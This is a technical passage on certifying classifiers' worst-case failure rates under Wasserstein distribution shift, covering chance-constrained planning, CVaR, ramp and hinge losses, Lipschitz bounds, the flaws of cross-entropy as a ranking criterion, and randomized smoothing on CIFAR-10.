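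Prescott and colleagues found that these estimates overstated the growth. On artificial Gaussian data, where the right answer was 84.13%, their search among half-spaces gave 84.18%, while the earlier method found only regions that grew to cover everything. On CIFAR-10, they found a half-space that grew only from 5.22% to 6.28% under the same 8/255 change. In Gaussian data, a half-space would grow that much if its boundary moved by 0.09σ.

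So for CIFAR-10, a nominal error rate of about 5% only forces the worst-case rate at infinite order to be slightly higher. But training may not be able to produce a classifier whose errors all fall in such a half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the search more realistic by adding a condition on how uncertain the labels in the region are.

Other theorems are meant to show that errors must lie close to inputs even for a classifier with no nominal errors, provided that each class is spread widely enough through the space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves, as a converse, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small volume.

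Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked this on three image sets (seeds, food and AI-generated pictures). They drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For the seeds, the average side of the box was about 45% of the full pixel range at 32 × 32 pixels and 5% at 96 × 96. With classes this compact, the theorem they tested gives a negative lower bound on the share of images near an error, which places no limit on that share.

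Their attacks nevertheless needed smaller changes per pixel as resolution rose. They trained 192 networks on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels and measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 on the food images and more than 20 on the AI-generated ones. They leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the image data or the design of the networks.

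The Euclidean distances increased instead, because a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many pixels as a 64 × 64 one. On the food images, the length of the change needed to reach the same 90% success rate rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Higher resolution therefore makes these classifiers look easier to push into failure under a per-pixel budget, but harder under a fixed Euclidean budget.

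## Planning and training with a limit on the worst-case failure rate

An engineer who is still choosing a design usually starts from a tolerable failure rate, ρ, and asks how large a shift the design can withstand before its failure rate exceeds ρ. Because the adversary moves the nearest inputs first, reaching a failure rate of ρ with N equally weighted inputs costs the sum of the ρN smallest distances divided by N. At order 1, the worst-case failure rate therefore stays at or below ρ exactly when

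(sum of the ρN smallest distances to failure) / N ≥ ε.

*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* proves this for every positive budget. For the ten-input test set and ρ = 50%, the five smallest distances are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. Their sum is 2.1, and dividing by ten gives the budget the design can withstand, 0.21. If ρN is not a whole number, the last distance is multiplied by the fractional part of ρN. For ρ = 25%, ρN is 2.5, so the sum is 0 + 0.2 + half of 0.4, which gives a budget of 0.04.

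The condition is useless at a budget of zero, because distances are never negative and so every design satisfies it. For example, the ten-input design would satisfy it at ρ = 5%, although 10% of the inputs already fail.

Which of two designs is better can depend on the target ρ. At ρ = 50%, the system that fails on two of its ten inputs and has a distance of 2 for the other eight can withstand a budget of 0.6, nearly three times as much as the first design. At ρ = 15%, it can't withstand any shift, while the first design can still withstand 0.01.

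*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) proves the corresponding condition for any finite order p, again with p-th powers of the distances and the budget. For the ten inputs at order 2 and ρ = 50%, the five smallest squared distances add up to 1.45. Dividing by ten gives 0.145, so the largest budget is √0.145, or about 0.38.

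### The average of the worst outcomes

In finance, the *conditional value-at-risk* at level ρ is the average of the worst share ρ of outcomes. For distances to failure, the worst outcomes are the smallest. The five smallest of the ten distances average 0.42, so this is the conditional value-at-risk of the distance at level 50%. Multiplying it by ρ gives 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, the budget found above. The general condition is

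ρ × CVaR_ρ(d) ≥ ε,

where CVaR_ρ(d) is the average of the smallest share ρ of distances. Xie (2018), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, proved this for finite samples, and Ho-Nguyen and Wright extended it to any nominal distribution.

The extension follows from the duality formula. The worst-case failure rate is at most ρ when some positive λ satisfies λε + E[max(0, 1 − λd)] ≤ ρ. Writing t for 1/λ, multiplying by t and rearranging gives

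ε ≤ ρt − E[max(0, t − d)].

The largest value of the right side over all t is ρ × CVaR_ρ(d). For the ten inputs and ρ = 50%, the right side is largest at t = 1, where it equals 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.21. This t is the threshold distance, where the worst half of the inputs ends.

The threshold distance, which corresponds to the value-at-risk in finance, would be a poor guide to safety on its own. If the inputs at distances 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 all moved to distance 0, the threshold distance would still be 1, but the average of the five smallest distances would fall from 0.42 to 0.2, and the budget the design can withstand from 0.21 to 0.1.

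### Planning with a chance constraint

A *chance constraint* requires a plan to work with at least a given probability, such as 90%. Hota and colleagues list robotics, energy systems and autonomous driving among its uses. The distributionally robust version requires the plan to reach that probability under every distribution in the Wasserstein ball. Among the plans that do, the planner looks for the one with the lowest objective value.

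Suppose a company ships one product to two warehouses, and a day counts as a failure if demand at either warehouse reaches the amount shipped there. Demand was 10 in the north and 4 in the south on Monday, and 6 and 8 on Tuesday. If the company ships 12 units north and 9 south, Monday's demand is 2 units from failure, because the north has 2 units to spare and the south has 5. Tuesday's is 1 unit from failure. If the company ships 11 north and 12 south instead, Monday's demand is 1 unit from failure and Tuesday's is 4.

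Changing the plan moves the boundary of the failure region, so it can also change which days are nearest to failure. The company therefore can't sort the days first and then choose a plan. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* gets around this by letting the solver choose a number t and a shortfall sᵢ ≥ 0 for each sample i, such that

ρNt − (s₁ + … + s_N) ≥ Nε, and dᵢ ≥ t − sᵢ for every i,

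where dᵢ is the distance to failure of sample i under the chosen plan. The left side of the first inequality can never exceed the sum of the ρN smallest distances, and it equals that sum for the best t and sᵢ. The solver can thus enforce the condition without ever sorting the samples.

The remaining difficulty is that the distance stays at zero once demand exceeds the shipment, even if the plan ships less. The solver therefore needs a yes-or-no variable for each sample, which records whether the plan may fail on it. If it may, the solver uses a distance of zero. Otherwise, the plan has to meet the demand, and the solver uses the smallest gap between shipment and demand. The result is a *mixed-integer program*, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such problems can take very long to solve, but the transport budget adds no yes-or-no variables beyond the one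 per sample that an ordinary chance constraint on the recorded samples already needs.

In one of the paper's numerical studies, five factories supply up to 50 distribution centers, and the plan has to meet demand at all of them with a probability of 90%. With 50 centers and 100 recorded demands, the ordinary chance-constrained problem took a median of about 22 minutes. With the smallest positive budget, 0.001, the median problem was still unsolved after an hour. The median fell to 20 seconds at the next budget and to between 5 and 7 seconds at larger ones. With a larger budget, the plan can fail on fewer samples, because each failing sample adds nothing to the sum of distances. The solver then has fewer combinations to try. With 150 recorded demands, the robust problem took about three minutes or more at most of these larger budgets.

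A second experiment measured how often the plans failed on new demands, using 20 distribution centers and between 100 and 1,000 recorded demands. The solver had a two-minute time limit, and the budget was chosen by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from planning. With fewer than 800 recorded demands, the ordinary plans failed on new demands well above the 10% target. The robust plans stayed close to the target and typically cost less than 2% more. An ordinary plan saves money by failing on as many recorded demands as the target allows and only just meeting others, so slightly different demands can raise its failure rate above the target. The new demands followed the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the results are evidence of protection against sampling error, not against a change in demand.

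### Cheaper substitutes for the exact condition

Planners with many samples often replace the exact condition with one that is easier to solve. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) analyze three such substitutes in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*.

The most common substitute limits the conditional value-at-risk of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues show that, for a single linear safety condition, this amounts to replacing distances with signed distances, which are negative for samples inside the failure region. They call the negative values "fictitious transportation savings", since each failing sample counts as if it gave budget back to the planner's adversary. Suppose the one failing input of the ten lies 1 unit inside the failure region. At ρ = 50%, the sum of the five smallest signed distances is 1.1 instead of 2.1, so the substitute certifies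 a budget of only 0.11. If that input lies 3 units inside, the sum is negative and the substitute rejects the design at every budget.

The substitute never accepts an unsafe plan, and it removes the yes-or-no variables. The problem becomes convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. The substitute is exact if the best plan has no failing samples, or if ρ is at most 1/N.

When a plan has several safety conditions, planners can also split the target among them, a method named after Bonferroni's inequality. This can be too strict when one event causes several failures. Suppose the target is 10% and a plan fails only on the 6% of days when a surge in demand overwhelms both warehouses. The plan meets the target, but at least one warehouse gets a share of 5% or less, so the method rejects the plan however it splits the 10%.

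The signed-distance substitute can handle that case but fails in others. Suppose only the north matters, the company can ship at most 0.5 units there, and demand is 1 on 6% of days and 0 on the rest. Even if the company ships the full 0.5, the worst 10% of days consists of the 6% with a shortfall of 0.5 and another 4% with a surplus of 0.5. The average surplus over those days is negative, so no plan satisfies the substitute. Splitting the target still works if the north gets nearly all of it.

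A third method, ALSO-X, finds the plan with the smallest average shortfall for a given cost limit, then adjusts the limit until the plan passes the exact test. In one of the paper's examples, this plan puts every sample on the boundary of the failure region, so the average shortfall is zero, but every distance to failure is also zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that each substitute can fail badly, but their examples have only two possible outcomes and they report no numerical comparison, so they don't show how often this happens. A planner can still check any finished plan against the exact condition, because this only requires computing and sorting the distances. *On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs* (2026) continues the work on substitutes.

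### Which linear classifier the budget selects

Training a classifier is also a choice of where to put the boundary of the failure region. A linear classifier with labels y of +1 and −1 answers with the sign of w·x + b. With Euclidean distances, the distance to failure of a labeled input is

d(x, y) = max(0, y(w·x + b)) / ‖w‖.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright choose w and b to minimize the worst-case failure rate at order 1 for a fixed budget. For very small budgets, that rate is the nominal failure rate plus ε/η, where η is the smallest distance among correctly classified inputs. The best classifier therefore makes the fewest errors on the training data and, among classifiers with equally few errors, has the largest η. If some classifier makes no errors on the training data, the best one is the *maximum-margin classifier*, a standard choice in machine learning. With N equally weighted inputs, the result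 holds for every budget below γ/N, where γ is that largest η, so the range is tiny for a large training set.

The classifier with the lowest worst-case failure rate can change as the budget grows. Suppose classifier A puts all ten training inputs at distance 0.3 from failure, while classifier B puts one at 0.2 and nine at 2. With a budget of 0.01, the worst-case failure rate is 3.3% for A and 5% for B. With a budget of 0.1, it is 33% for A and 14% for B. A has the larger margin, but B has the lower worst-case failure rate once the budget exceeds about 0.032, because after the first input the adversary has to move each of B's other inputs a distance of 2.

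Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, in general, the best classifier for a budget ε has the highest conditional value-at-risk of the distance at level ρ, which is the average of the smallest fraction ρ of distances. The level ρ is the lowest worst-case failure rate that any classifier can achieve under that budget. In the example with ε = 0.1, ρ is 14%, and the smallest 14% of distances average 0.71 for B and 0.3 for A. A larger budget raises ρ, so training takes more inputs into account.

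### From the worst-case rate to ramp loss

To train the classifier, we need to write the duality formula's objective, λε + E[max(0, 1 − λd)], in terms of w and b. Rescaling w and b by the same positive number doesn't change any of the classifier's answers, so we can choose the scale that makes ‖w‖ equal to λ. Then λd is simply max(0, y(w·x + b)), and the objective becomes

ε‖w‖ + average of L(y(w·x + b)),

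where L(r) is 1 if r ≤ 0, 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r ≥ 1. This function is the *ramp loss*. The term ε‖w‖ is a regularizer, a penalty on large weights of the kind that engineers often add to prevent overfitting. Here it comes from the transport budget. At the best solution, 1/‖w‖ is the threshold distance, and inputs farther than that from failure have zero loss.

Replacing distances with signed distances in the same derivation gives the better-known *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − r). Hinge loss is convex, but it keeps growing as a misclassified input moves farther onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few badly mislabeled inputs can shift the boundary a lot. Ramp loss is at most 1 for any input.

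Ho-Nguyen and Wright compared smoothed versions of the hinge and ramp losses on artificial data with 10 dimensions and 10,000 training points. They corrupted about 5%, 10% or 15% of the points by flipping positive labels to negative and moving those points farther from the true boundary. On 100,000 clean test points, the hinge-loss classifier's error rate rose sharply with the share of corrupted points, while the ramp-loss classifier's was much more stable. The ramp-loss classifier also had an equal or higher conditional value-at-risk of the distance at every level, so by the condition above it could withstand at least as large a shift for every target failure rate.

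This experiment changed labels in the training data. A label-preserving transport budget does not allow such changes, and the inputs in later use were not corrupted, so the error rates mainly show resistance to mislabeled outliers. The distances on clean test data are more direct evidence about distribution shift, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data.

### Can training find the best classifier?

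The main objection to ramp loss is that it is not convex, so a method that improves the classifier in small steps can stop at a local minimum, a solution that is not the best but that no small change improves. Solving a mixed-integer program can find the best solution, but this becomes too slow for large training sets.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright reply first with an experiment. On data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, they trained from 20 random starting points on each of 10 datasets and checked whether every run on a dataset reached the same solution. With 10 dimensions, 1,600 training examples were enough for the runs to agree on all 10 datasets, for each of three input distributions. With 40 dimensions, this required 6,400 examples for the two normal distributions and 12,800 for the heavier-tailed one.

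They also prove that training can stop at only one solution if the labels follow a linear rule, the input distribution is the same in every direction, and b is fixed at zero. To stop, the regularizer's pull along w must balance the combined pull of the inputs with scores between 0 and 1. Training can't stop while w points in the wrong direction, because the true boundary then cuts through this group of inputs unevenly and their combined pull is not along w.

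The proof is for the full input distribution, though Ho-Nguyen and Wright expect the result to hold for large samples too. Real data are rarely distributed the same way in every direction, and a neural network's distance to failure has no simple formula like the one for a linear classifier. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing for simple linear problems but not for most others.

### Training at one fixed radius

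The more common approach to robust training minimizes the pointwise robust failure rate at a fixed radius r. This rate is zero for every error-free classifier whose margin exceeds r. When such classifiers exist, the objective doesn't favor the one with the largest margin, so the result depends on the training algorithm. Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite results showing that gradient descent can reach a margin of r, but the number of steps needed to guarantee this grows as r approaches the largest possible margin. Minimizing their own objective gives the largest margin at any sufficiently small budget, whichever algorithm is used to solve it.

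The fixed-radius objective can also change abruptly with r. Every input to classifier A is 0.3 from failure, so A's pointwise robust failure rate is zero at r = 0.1 and r = 0.25, but 100% at r = 0.35. Classifier B's rate is zero at r = 0.1 and 10% at both r = 0.25 and r = 0.35. An engineer who sets r slightly too high would reject A despite its margin of 0.3.

A fixed radius is still appropriate when the attacker has a separate limit on how far it can move each input. If r is 0.25, such an attacker can never make A fail but can make B fail on 10% of inputs. Training at order 1 with a budget of 0.1 would still result in B.

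## Cross-entropy and the failure indicator: where Lipschitz bounds stop working

A neural network's distance to failure has no simple formula. The *failure indicator* is 1 if an input fails and 0 if it doesn't, but engineers usually train networks on a graded penalty in its place, called a *surrogate loss*. The most common is *cross-entropy*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 0.69 if it is 50%. A standard inequality limits how much a shift can raise a graded loss, but it does not extend to the failure indicator.

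### The Lipschitz bound

A loss ℓ has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|ℓ(y) − ℓ(x)| ≤ L‖y − x‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. Suppose a transport plan turns the nominal distribution P into Q by moving inputs an average distance of at most ε. Probability that moves from x to y raises the loss by at most L‖y − x‖, and averaging this over the plan gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + Lε.

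Suppose a shelf sags at most 0.3 millimeters more for each extra kilogram. If the loads on it change by 0.05 kilograms on average, the average sag rises by at most 0.015 millimeters. The bound also holds for higher-order Wasserstein distances, because a higher-order ball lies inside the order-1 ball of the same radius.

Lipschitz bounds are attractive because they avoid a search for the worst distribution. The analyst needs only the average loss on the test set and one number that describes the model, the Lipschitz constant L. In training, a penalty Lε on steep models replaces the search. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) showed that worst-case training of linear models reduces to tractable convex problems for many common losses. For neural networks, the paper approximates worst-case training by ordinary training with a convex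 penalty.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved that the bound is exact at order 1 for linear classifiers with fixed labels and losses such as the hinge loss. But a shift that nearly reaches the bound may cause very few failures. Suppose the weights have length 2, the budget is 0.1 and every input has a score of 3, where a score of 0 or less is an error. The bound allows the average hinge loss to rise by 0.2. An adversary can get almost all of that increase by moving one input in a million a distance of 100,000, because hinge loss keeps growing as an input moves farther onto the wrong side. This raises the failure rate by only one in a million. With the same budget, the adversary could raise the failure rate to about 6.7% by moving that share of the inputs to the boundary, which is 1.5 away.

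Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, extend the exact result to more losses and transport costs. They point out that the Lipschitz inequality alone can't guarantee equality, because it also holds for any constant larger than L. Equality requires the loss to rise at a rate close to L along moves the adversary can make.

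### Why the constant is hard to find for deep networks

A deep network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. This product can be much larger than the network's actual constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be a direction that the next layer shrinks.

Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant of the pair is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about a million.

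Exact methods avoid this looseness but require a lot of computation. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An exact method may have to consider both possibilities for every unit whose input has an uncertain sign, and s such units can produce 2^s cases. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) contrasts exact methods with methods that enclose each unit's behavior between simple linear bounds. The running time of the latter grows only in proportion to the number of weights, but their bounds may be loose.

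Even an exact global Lipschitz constant can give a pessimistic bound, because it is set by the steepest point in the whole input space, and the adversary may be unable to move any input that far within the allowed Wasserstein distance.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi introduced a way around the global constant in 2018, and certified training with smooth losses began with their work. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes by at most S times the distance moved. At order 2, an adversary who faces a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost moves each input x to the point y that maximizes

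ℓ(y) − λ‖y − x‖².

If λ is greater than S/2, the penalty curves downward faster than the loss can curve upward, so the expression has a single peak that gradient steps can find. By weak duality, the average peak height plus λε² is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The engineer trains the network to lower this bound.

Le and colleagues cite this work as an example of Wasserstein methods for training neural classifiers. Because the guarantee restricts λ to values above S/2, the bound can be loose for large budgets, where a smaller λ would be better. The guarantee also covers only the smooth loss used in training, not the failure indicator, which isn't smooth.

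### The jump at the boundary

The bracket holds a load of 99.999 kilograms and breaks at 100. Between these two loads the failure indicator changes by 1 over a distance of 0.001, a ratio of 1,000. With a lower load of 99.999999 kilograms, the ratio is a million. The ratio grows without bound as the lower load approaches 100, so the failure indicator has no Lipschitz constant.

This matters in practice if many inputs lie just outside the failure region. If 30% of the loads were 99.999 kilograms, an average change of 0.0003 kilograms could break 30% of the brackets.

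Using gradients instead leads to the opposite error. For smooth losses and small budgets, Gao and colleagues approximate the worst-case loss by the nominal loss plus ε times a measure of the gradient's size, which at order 2 is the root mean square of the gradient's length over the data. The failure indicator is flat except at the boundary, so its gradient is zero at almost every input, and the approximation would predict that no shift adds failures.

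### Square-root growth

The true increase is between these two extremes. Suppose the distances to failure have density *a* just above zero, which means that for small t the share of inputs with distances between 0 and t is about *a*t. Moving all of these inputs into the failure region uses

∫₀ᵗ s·*a* ds = *a*t²/2

of the order-1 budget. Setting this equal to ε gives a threshold distance of t = √(2ε/*a*), so the failure rate rises by about

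*a*t = √(2*a*ε).

The slope of this curve is √(*a*/(2ε)), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. For any constant L, the true increase exceeds Lε at every budget below about 2*a*/L².

For the distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, *a* is 1 and the formula is exact for budgets up to 0.5:

| Budget at order 1 | Worst-case failure rate | Failure rate divided by budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 10 |
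| 0.0002 | 2% | 100 |
| 0.000002 | 0.2% | 1,000 |

Reducing the budget by a factor of 100 lowers the worst-case failure rate by only a factor of 10.

For the drone, the density at the wall is φ(3), or 0.0044 per meter. If the drones move by a millionth of a meter on average, the formula gives an increase of 0.0094 percentage points, and the exact increase is 0.0095. With a budget of 0.1 meters, the formula gives 3.0 percentage points, but the exact increase is 8.4. The formula is accurate for small budgets but can be badly wrong for larger ones. Here it is too low because it assumes a constant density, while flights become much more common farther from the wall.

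The same derivation at order p gives an increase proportional to ε^(p/(p+1)). At order 2 the exponent is 2/3, so the slope at ε = 0 is still infinite. At infinite order, the adversary can push only the inputs within ε of failure into failure, and the increase is *a*ε. For evenly spread distances and ε = 0.02, the worst-case failure rates are 20% at order 1, 10.6% at order 2 and 2% at infinite order.

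According to Le and colleagues, Yang and Gao (2022) relate the effect of a Wasserstein budget on zero-one loss to the budget and the density near the decision boundary. At order 1, halving the number of failures that a small shift adds requires cutting this density to a quarter.

*Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2024) applies this result to detectors, which use data to decide between two hypotheses, and uses a randomized version of the Wasserstein distance. When the randomization is small compared with the budget, designing a robust detector is approximately the same as designing an ordinary one with a penalty on the density of distances at zero. The penalty discourages detectors that get many samples right by only a small margin.

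### Replacing the jump with a ramp

The repair is to replace the failure indicator with a function that is never below it and has a finite slope. For any width r > 0, define

g_r(x) = max(0, 1 − d(x)/r).

This function is 1 inside the failure region, falls steadily with distance and reaches zero at distance r. Moving an input by some distance changes d(x) by at most that distance, so g_r has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. The failure rate under any distribution is at most the average of g_r, and the Lipschitz bound then gives

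worst-case failure rate ≤ E[g_r(X)] + ε/r.

A narrow ramp counts few inputs besides the actual failures, but its steep slope makes the second term large. Widening the ramp shrinks that term but counts more inputs that are far from failure.

With λ = 1/r, the right side is the order-1 duality formula, so minimizing it over all widths r gives the exact worst-case failure rate. The minimizing width is the threshold distance, which is 0.5 for the ten test inputs with a budget of 0.1.

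The ramp also explains the square root. If the distances have density *a* near zero, the average ramp adds about *a*r/2 to the nominal failure rate. The sum *a*r/2 + ε/r is smallest at r = √(2ε/*a*), where it equals √(2*a*ε). The best ramp therefore gets steeper as the budget shrinks, so no single Lipschitz constant works for all budgets.

Another fix is to add random noise to each input before classifying it, which turns the failure indicator's jump into a smooth change in the probability of failure.

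### Two recent alternatives to a global constant

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with a curve. For each distance t, Chu finds the largest increase in loss from moving any test input by at most t, then takes the lowest concave curve on or above these values. The curve's value at the budget ε bounds how much an order-1 shift can raise the average loss. This bound is never worse than the Lipschitz bound, and it can be finite for losses that have no Lipschitz constant.

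Chu's theorem covers the failure indicator. The largest increase is 0 for t below η, the smallest distance to failure among passing inputs, and 1 for t at or above η. So the concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 at distance 0 to 1 at distance η, then stays flat. For the ten test inputs, η is 0.2, so a budget of 0.1 gives a bound of 10% + 0.1/0.2 = 60%.

The same theorem gives a lower bound, which for the failure indicator amounts to allowing each input its own average movement of ε. The adversary can then move half the probability on the input at distance 0.2, a quarter of the probability on the input at 0.4, and so on, which produces a failure rate of 23.2%. Chu's two bounds place the worst-case failure rate between 23.2% and 60%, while the full list of distances gives exactly 38%.

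The upper bound is loose because it treats every passing input as if it were as close to failure as the nearest one. A larger test set usually contains an input closer to the boundary, and the bound becomes useless once ε reaches that input's distance.

For deep networks, Chu builds the curve layer by layer. This gives a tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant for layers whose output can change only by a limited amount. A sigmoid unit, for example, has outputs between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. If its input changes by 10, the Lipschitz bound allows the output to change by 2.5, while Chu's curve allows 0.99. But for ReLU units, linear layers and cross-entropy, the curve is a straight line with the usual Lipschitz slope, so the bound is no tighter for a classifier built only from these.

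The layer-by-layer version has to hold at every possible input, including those at the decision boundary. For the failure indicator, the curve would therefore have to be at least 1 at any positive distance, so the bound would always reach 100%.

Gokavarapu and colleagues still use a Lipschitz constant but require it to be proved. They bound the worst-case loss by the nominal loss plus the product of the budget and two constants, one for the network and one for how fast the loss can change with the network's output. The second constant must be finite, so the bound does not apply to the failure indicator.

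The argument also doesn't account for label changes. It assumes that each input's label follows the same rule before and after the shift, so an input that moves can acquire a new label. Suppose the correct label changes from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, but a predictor always answers 0. The predictor's Lipschitz constant is zero, so the bound allows no increase in loss, yet moving inputs from just below 0.5 to just above it turns correct answers into errors. The bound does hold if each input keeps its original label, as a label-preserving transport cost requires.

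One of their methods for finding a local constant is also unsound. It divides the range of a network's output over a region by the radius of a ball inside that region, but a function can stay within a narrow range and still be steep. For example, 0.01 × sin(1000x) varies by only 0.02 between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 10.

### Certified radii from score margins

A Lipschitz constant is still useful if the analyst applies it to the classifier's scores instead of the failure indicator. A classifier scores each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The *score margin* of a correctly classified input is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

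Suppose each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Moving the input a distance s lowers the correct label's score by at most Ls and raises any other score by at most Ls, so the margin falls by at most 2Ls. The classifier can't fail until the margin reaches zero, which gives

d(x) ≥ margin / (2L).

The right side is a certified radius. If the correct label's score is 7, the next highest is 4 and L is 5, the radius is (7 − 4)/(2 × 5) = 0.3. An input that already fails has a radius of zero. If L is instead a constant for the whole list of scores, measured by Euclidean distance, the difference between two scores has a constant of at most √2 × L, so √2 replaces the 2 in the formula.

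Replacing the distances to failure with the certified radii gives an upper bound on the worst-case failure rate. This method uses each input's margin and works despite the jump in the failure indicator, because the scores change gradually even where the answer changes suddenly.

A loose constant still weakens the bound. If L is twice as large as necessary, every radius is half as long as it could be, which has the same effect on the bound as doubling the budget. Suppose the correct constant gives radii equal to the true distances of the ten test inputs, and the budget is 0.1. The bound is then 38%, but it rises to 49% if the constant is twice as large as necessary and to 90% if it is ten times as large.

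The analyst can check a ball around each input directly instead of using a global constant. If a verifier proves that the margin stays positive throughout a ball of radius r, r is a certified radius. Gokavarapu and colleagues use a condition of this kind in one of their network verification examples. A failed proof doesn't mean that the ball contains an error, because the verifier's bounds may be loose.

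### How cross-entropy can rank classifiers wrongly

Cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a classifier mislabels an input, at least one wrong label has a probability as high as the correct label's, so the correct label's probability is at most 50% and the cross-entropy on that input is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The failure rate is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by log 2. For example, a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.3 guarantees a worst-case failure rate of at most about 43%.

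This bound can be very loose, because correct answers can also have high cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier with ten labels is shown a photograph of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 11% and each other label about 9.9%. It is right, but its cross-entropy is 2.2. Another classifier that gives "cat" 49% and "dog" 51% for the same photograph is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

Le and colleagues asked which losses always rank classifiers in the same order as the failure indicator. They proved that a loss does this for every test set, every positive budget and every pair of classifiers only if it has the form

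ℓ = b_y + *a* × (failure indicator).

Here *a* is a positive constant (unrelated to the density above), and b_y is an offset that may depend on the correct label y but not on the classifier's scores. A label-preserving shift can't change how common each label is, so the offset adds the same amount to every classifier's worst-case loss. The theorem holds at every order.

The proof first rules out any loss that varies among correct answers. Suppose classifier A is right on every input but assigns the correct label a probability of only 55%, for a cross-entropy of 0.60. Classifier B assigns the correct label 99% on nine-tenths of the inputs and 5% on the rest, where it is wrong. B's average cross-entropy is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.31, which is lower than A's even though B fails on 10% of the inputs.

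By similar arguments, all errors on the same label must have the same loss, and the difference in loss between a wrong and a right answer must be the same for every label. If an error on a cat adds 1 to the loss and an error on a dog adds 3, a classifier that fails on 60% of the inputs, all cats, has a lower average loss than one that fails on 40%, all dogs.

None of these examples involves a shift. To extend them to positive budgets, Le and colleagues place the test inputs far apart and keep each classifier's scores constant in a large ball around each input. The adversary can then change the scores on only a tiny share of the probability mass. The disagreement therefore comes from the loss itself, so calculating the worst-case cross-entropy exactly would not remove it.

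A second theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. For any positive budget, Le and colleagues construct a test set and two classifiers, one with a worst-case failure rate of zero and the other with a rate as close to 100% as desired. The classifier that almost always fails has the lower worst-case cross-entropy. The result also holds for hinge loss, logistic loss and several losses used in attacks.

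A version with two labels and an order-1 budget of 0.1 needs only one test input. Classifier A assigns the correct label 99% probability everywhere except at one point, 0.111 from the test input, where the two labels tie, which counts as an error. The adversary can move 90% of the probability to that point, since 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.1, so A fails with probability 0.9. Its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. Classifier B assigns the correct label 51% probability everywhere, so it never fails under any allowed shift, but its cross-entropy is higher, at 0.67.

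These classifiers are artificial, so they don't show how often the problem affects trained networks. Le and colleagues compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with eight that other researchers had trained. For each network, they searched for nearby misclassified images, then chose the worst shift among the candidates separately for failure rate and cross-entropy. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher worst-case accuracy than the standard network but also higher worst-case cross-entropy, at orders 1, 2 and infinity. Choosing whichever of these two networks had the lower worst-case cross-entropy would therefore select the one with more worst-case failures.

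A search for extreme disagreements found, for each of the eight pairs, an unmodified CIFAR-10 image that one network misclassified while the other classified it and all its shifted candidates correctly. The network that was wrong had the lower cross-entropy. With that image as the whole test set, its failure rate was 100% and the other network's was 0%.

The single-image examples are weaker evidence because Le and colleagues selected the images to produce this result. In these images, cross-entropy was at its highest before any shift, so leaving the image unchanged was one of the worst shifts. The comparison on the full test set is more relevant to choosing a network, but it relies on searches that may have missed worse shifts.

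Cross-entropy can still help an attacker find errors, but Le and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Robey and others that the allowed change with the highest cross-entropy does not always cause an error, even when another allowed change would. They recommend using surrogate losses to guide the search for nearby errors, then counting failures to decide which inputs to move.

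## Color shifts on CIFAR-10: a guarantee from randomizing the input

The upper bounds so far have needed distances to failure, lower bounds on those distances, or a Lipschitz constant. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) guarantee an image classifier's accuracy under shift without any of these, by changing the system. Their system, the *randomized model*, alters each image at random, runs an ordinary classifier (the *base classifier*) once on the altered copy, and returns the answer.

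The random alteration removes the jump at the boundary. Suppose a base classifier fails on every reading of 100 or more, and the system adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reading before classifying it. Without the noise, the classifier never fails at 99.999 and always fails at 100. With the noise, the chance of failing is 49.96% at 99.999 and 50% at 100. The randomized model's failure rate is the average of this chance over all inputs.

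### From two images to a whole distribution

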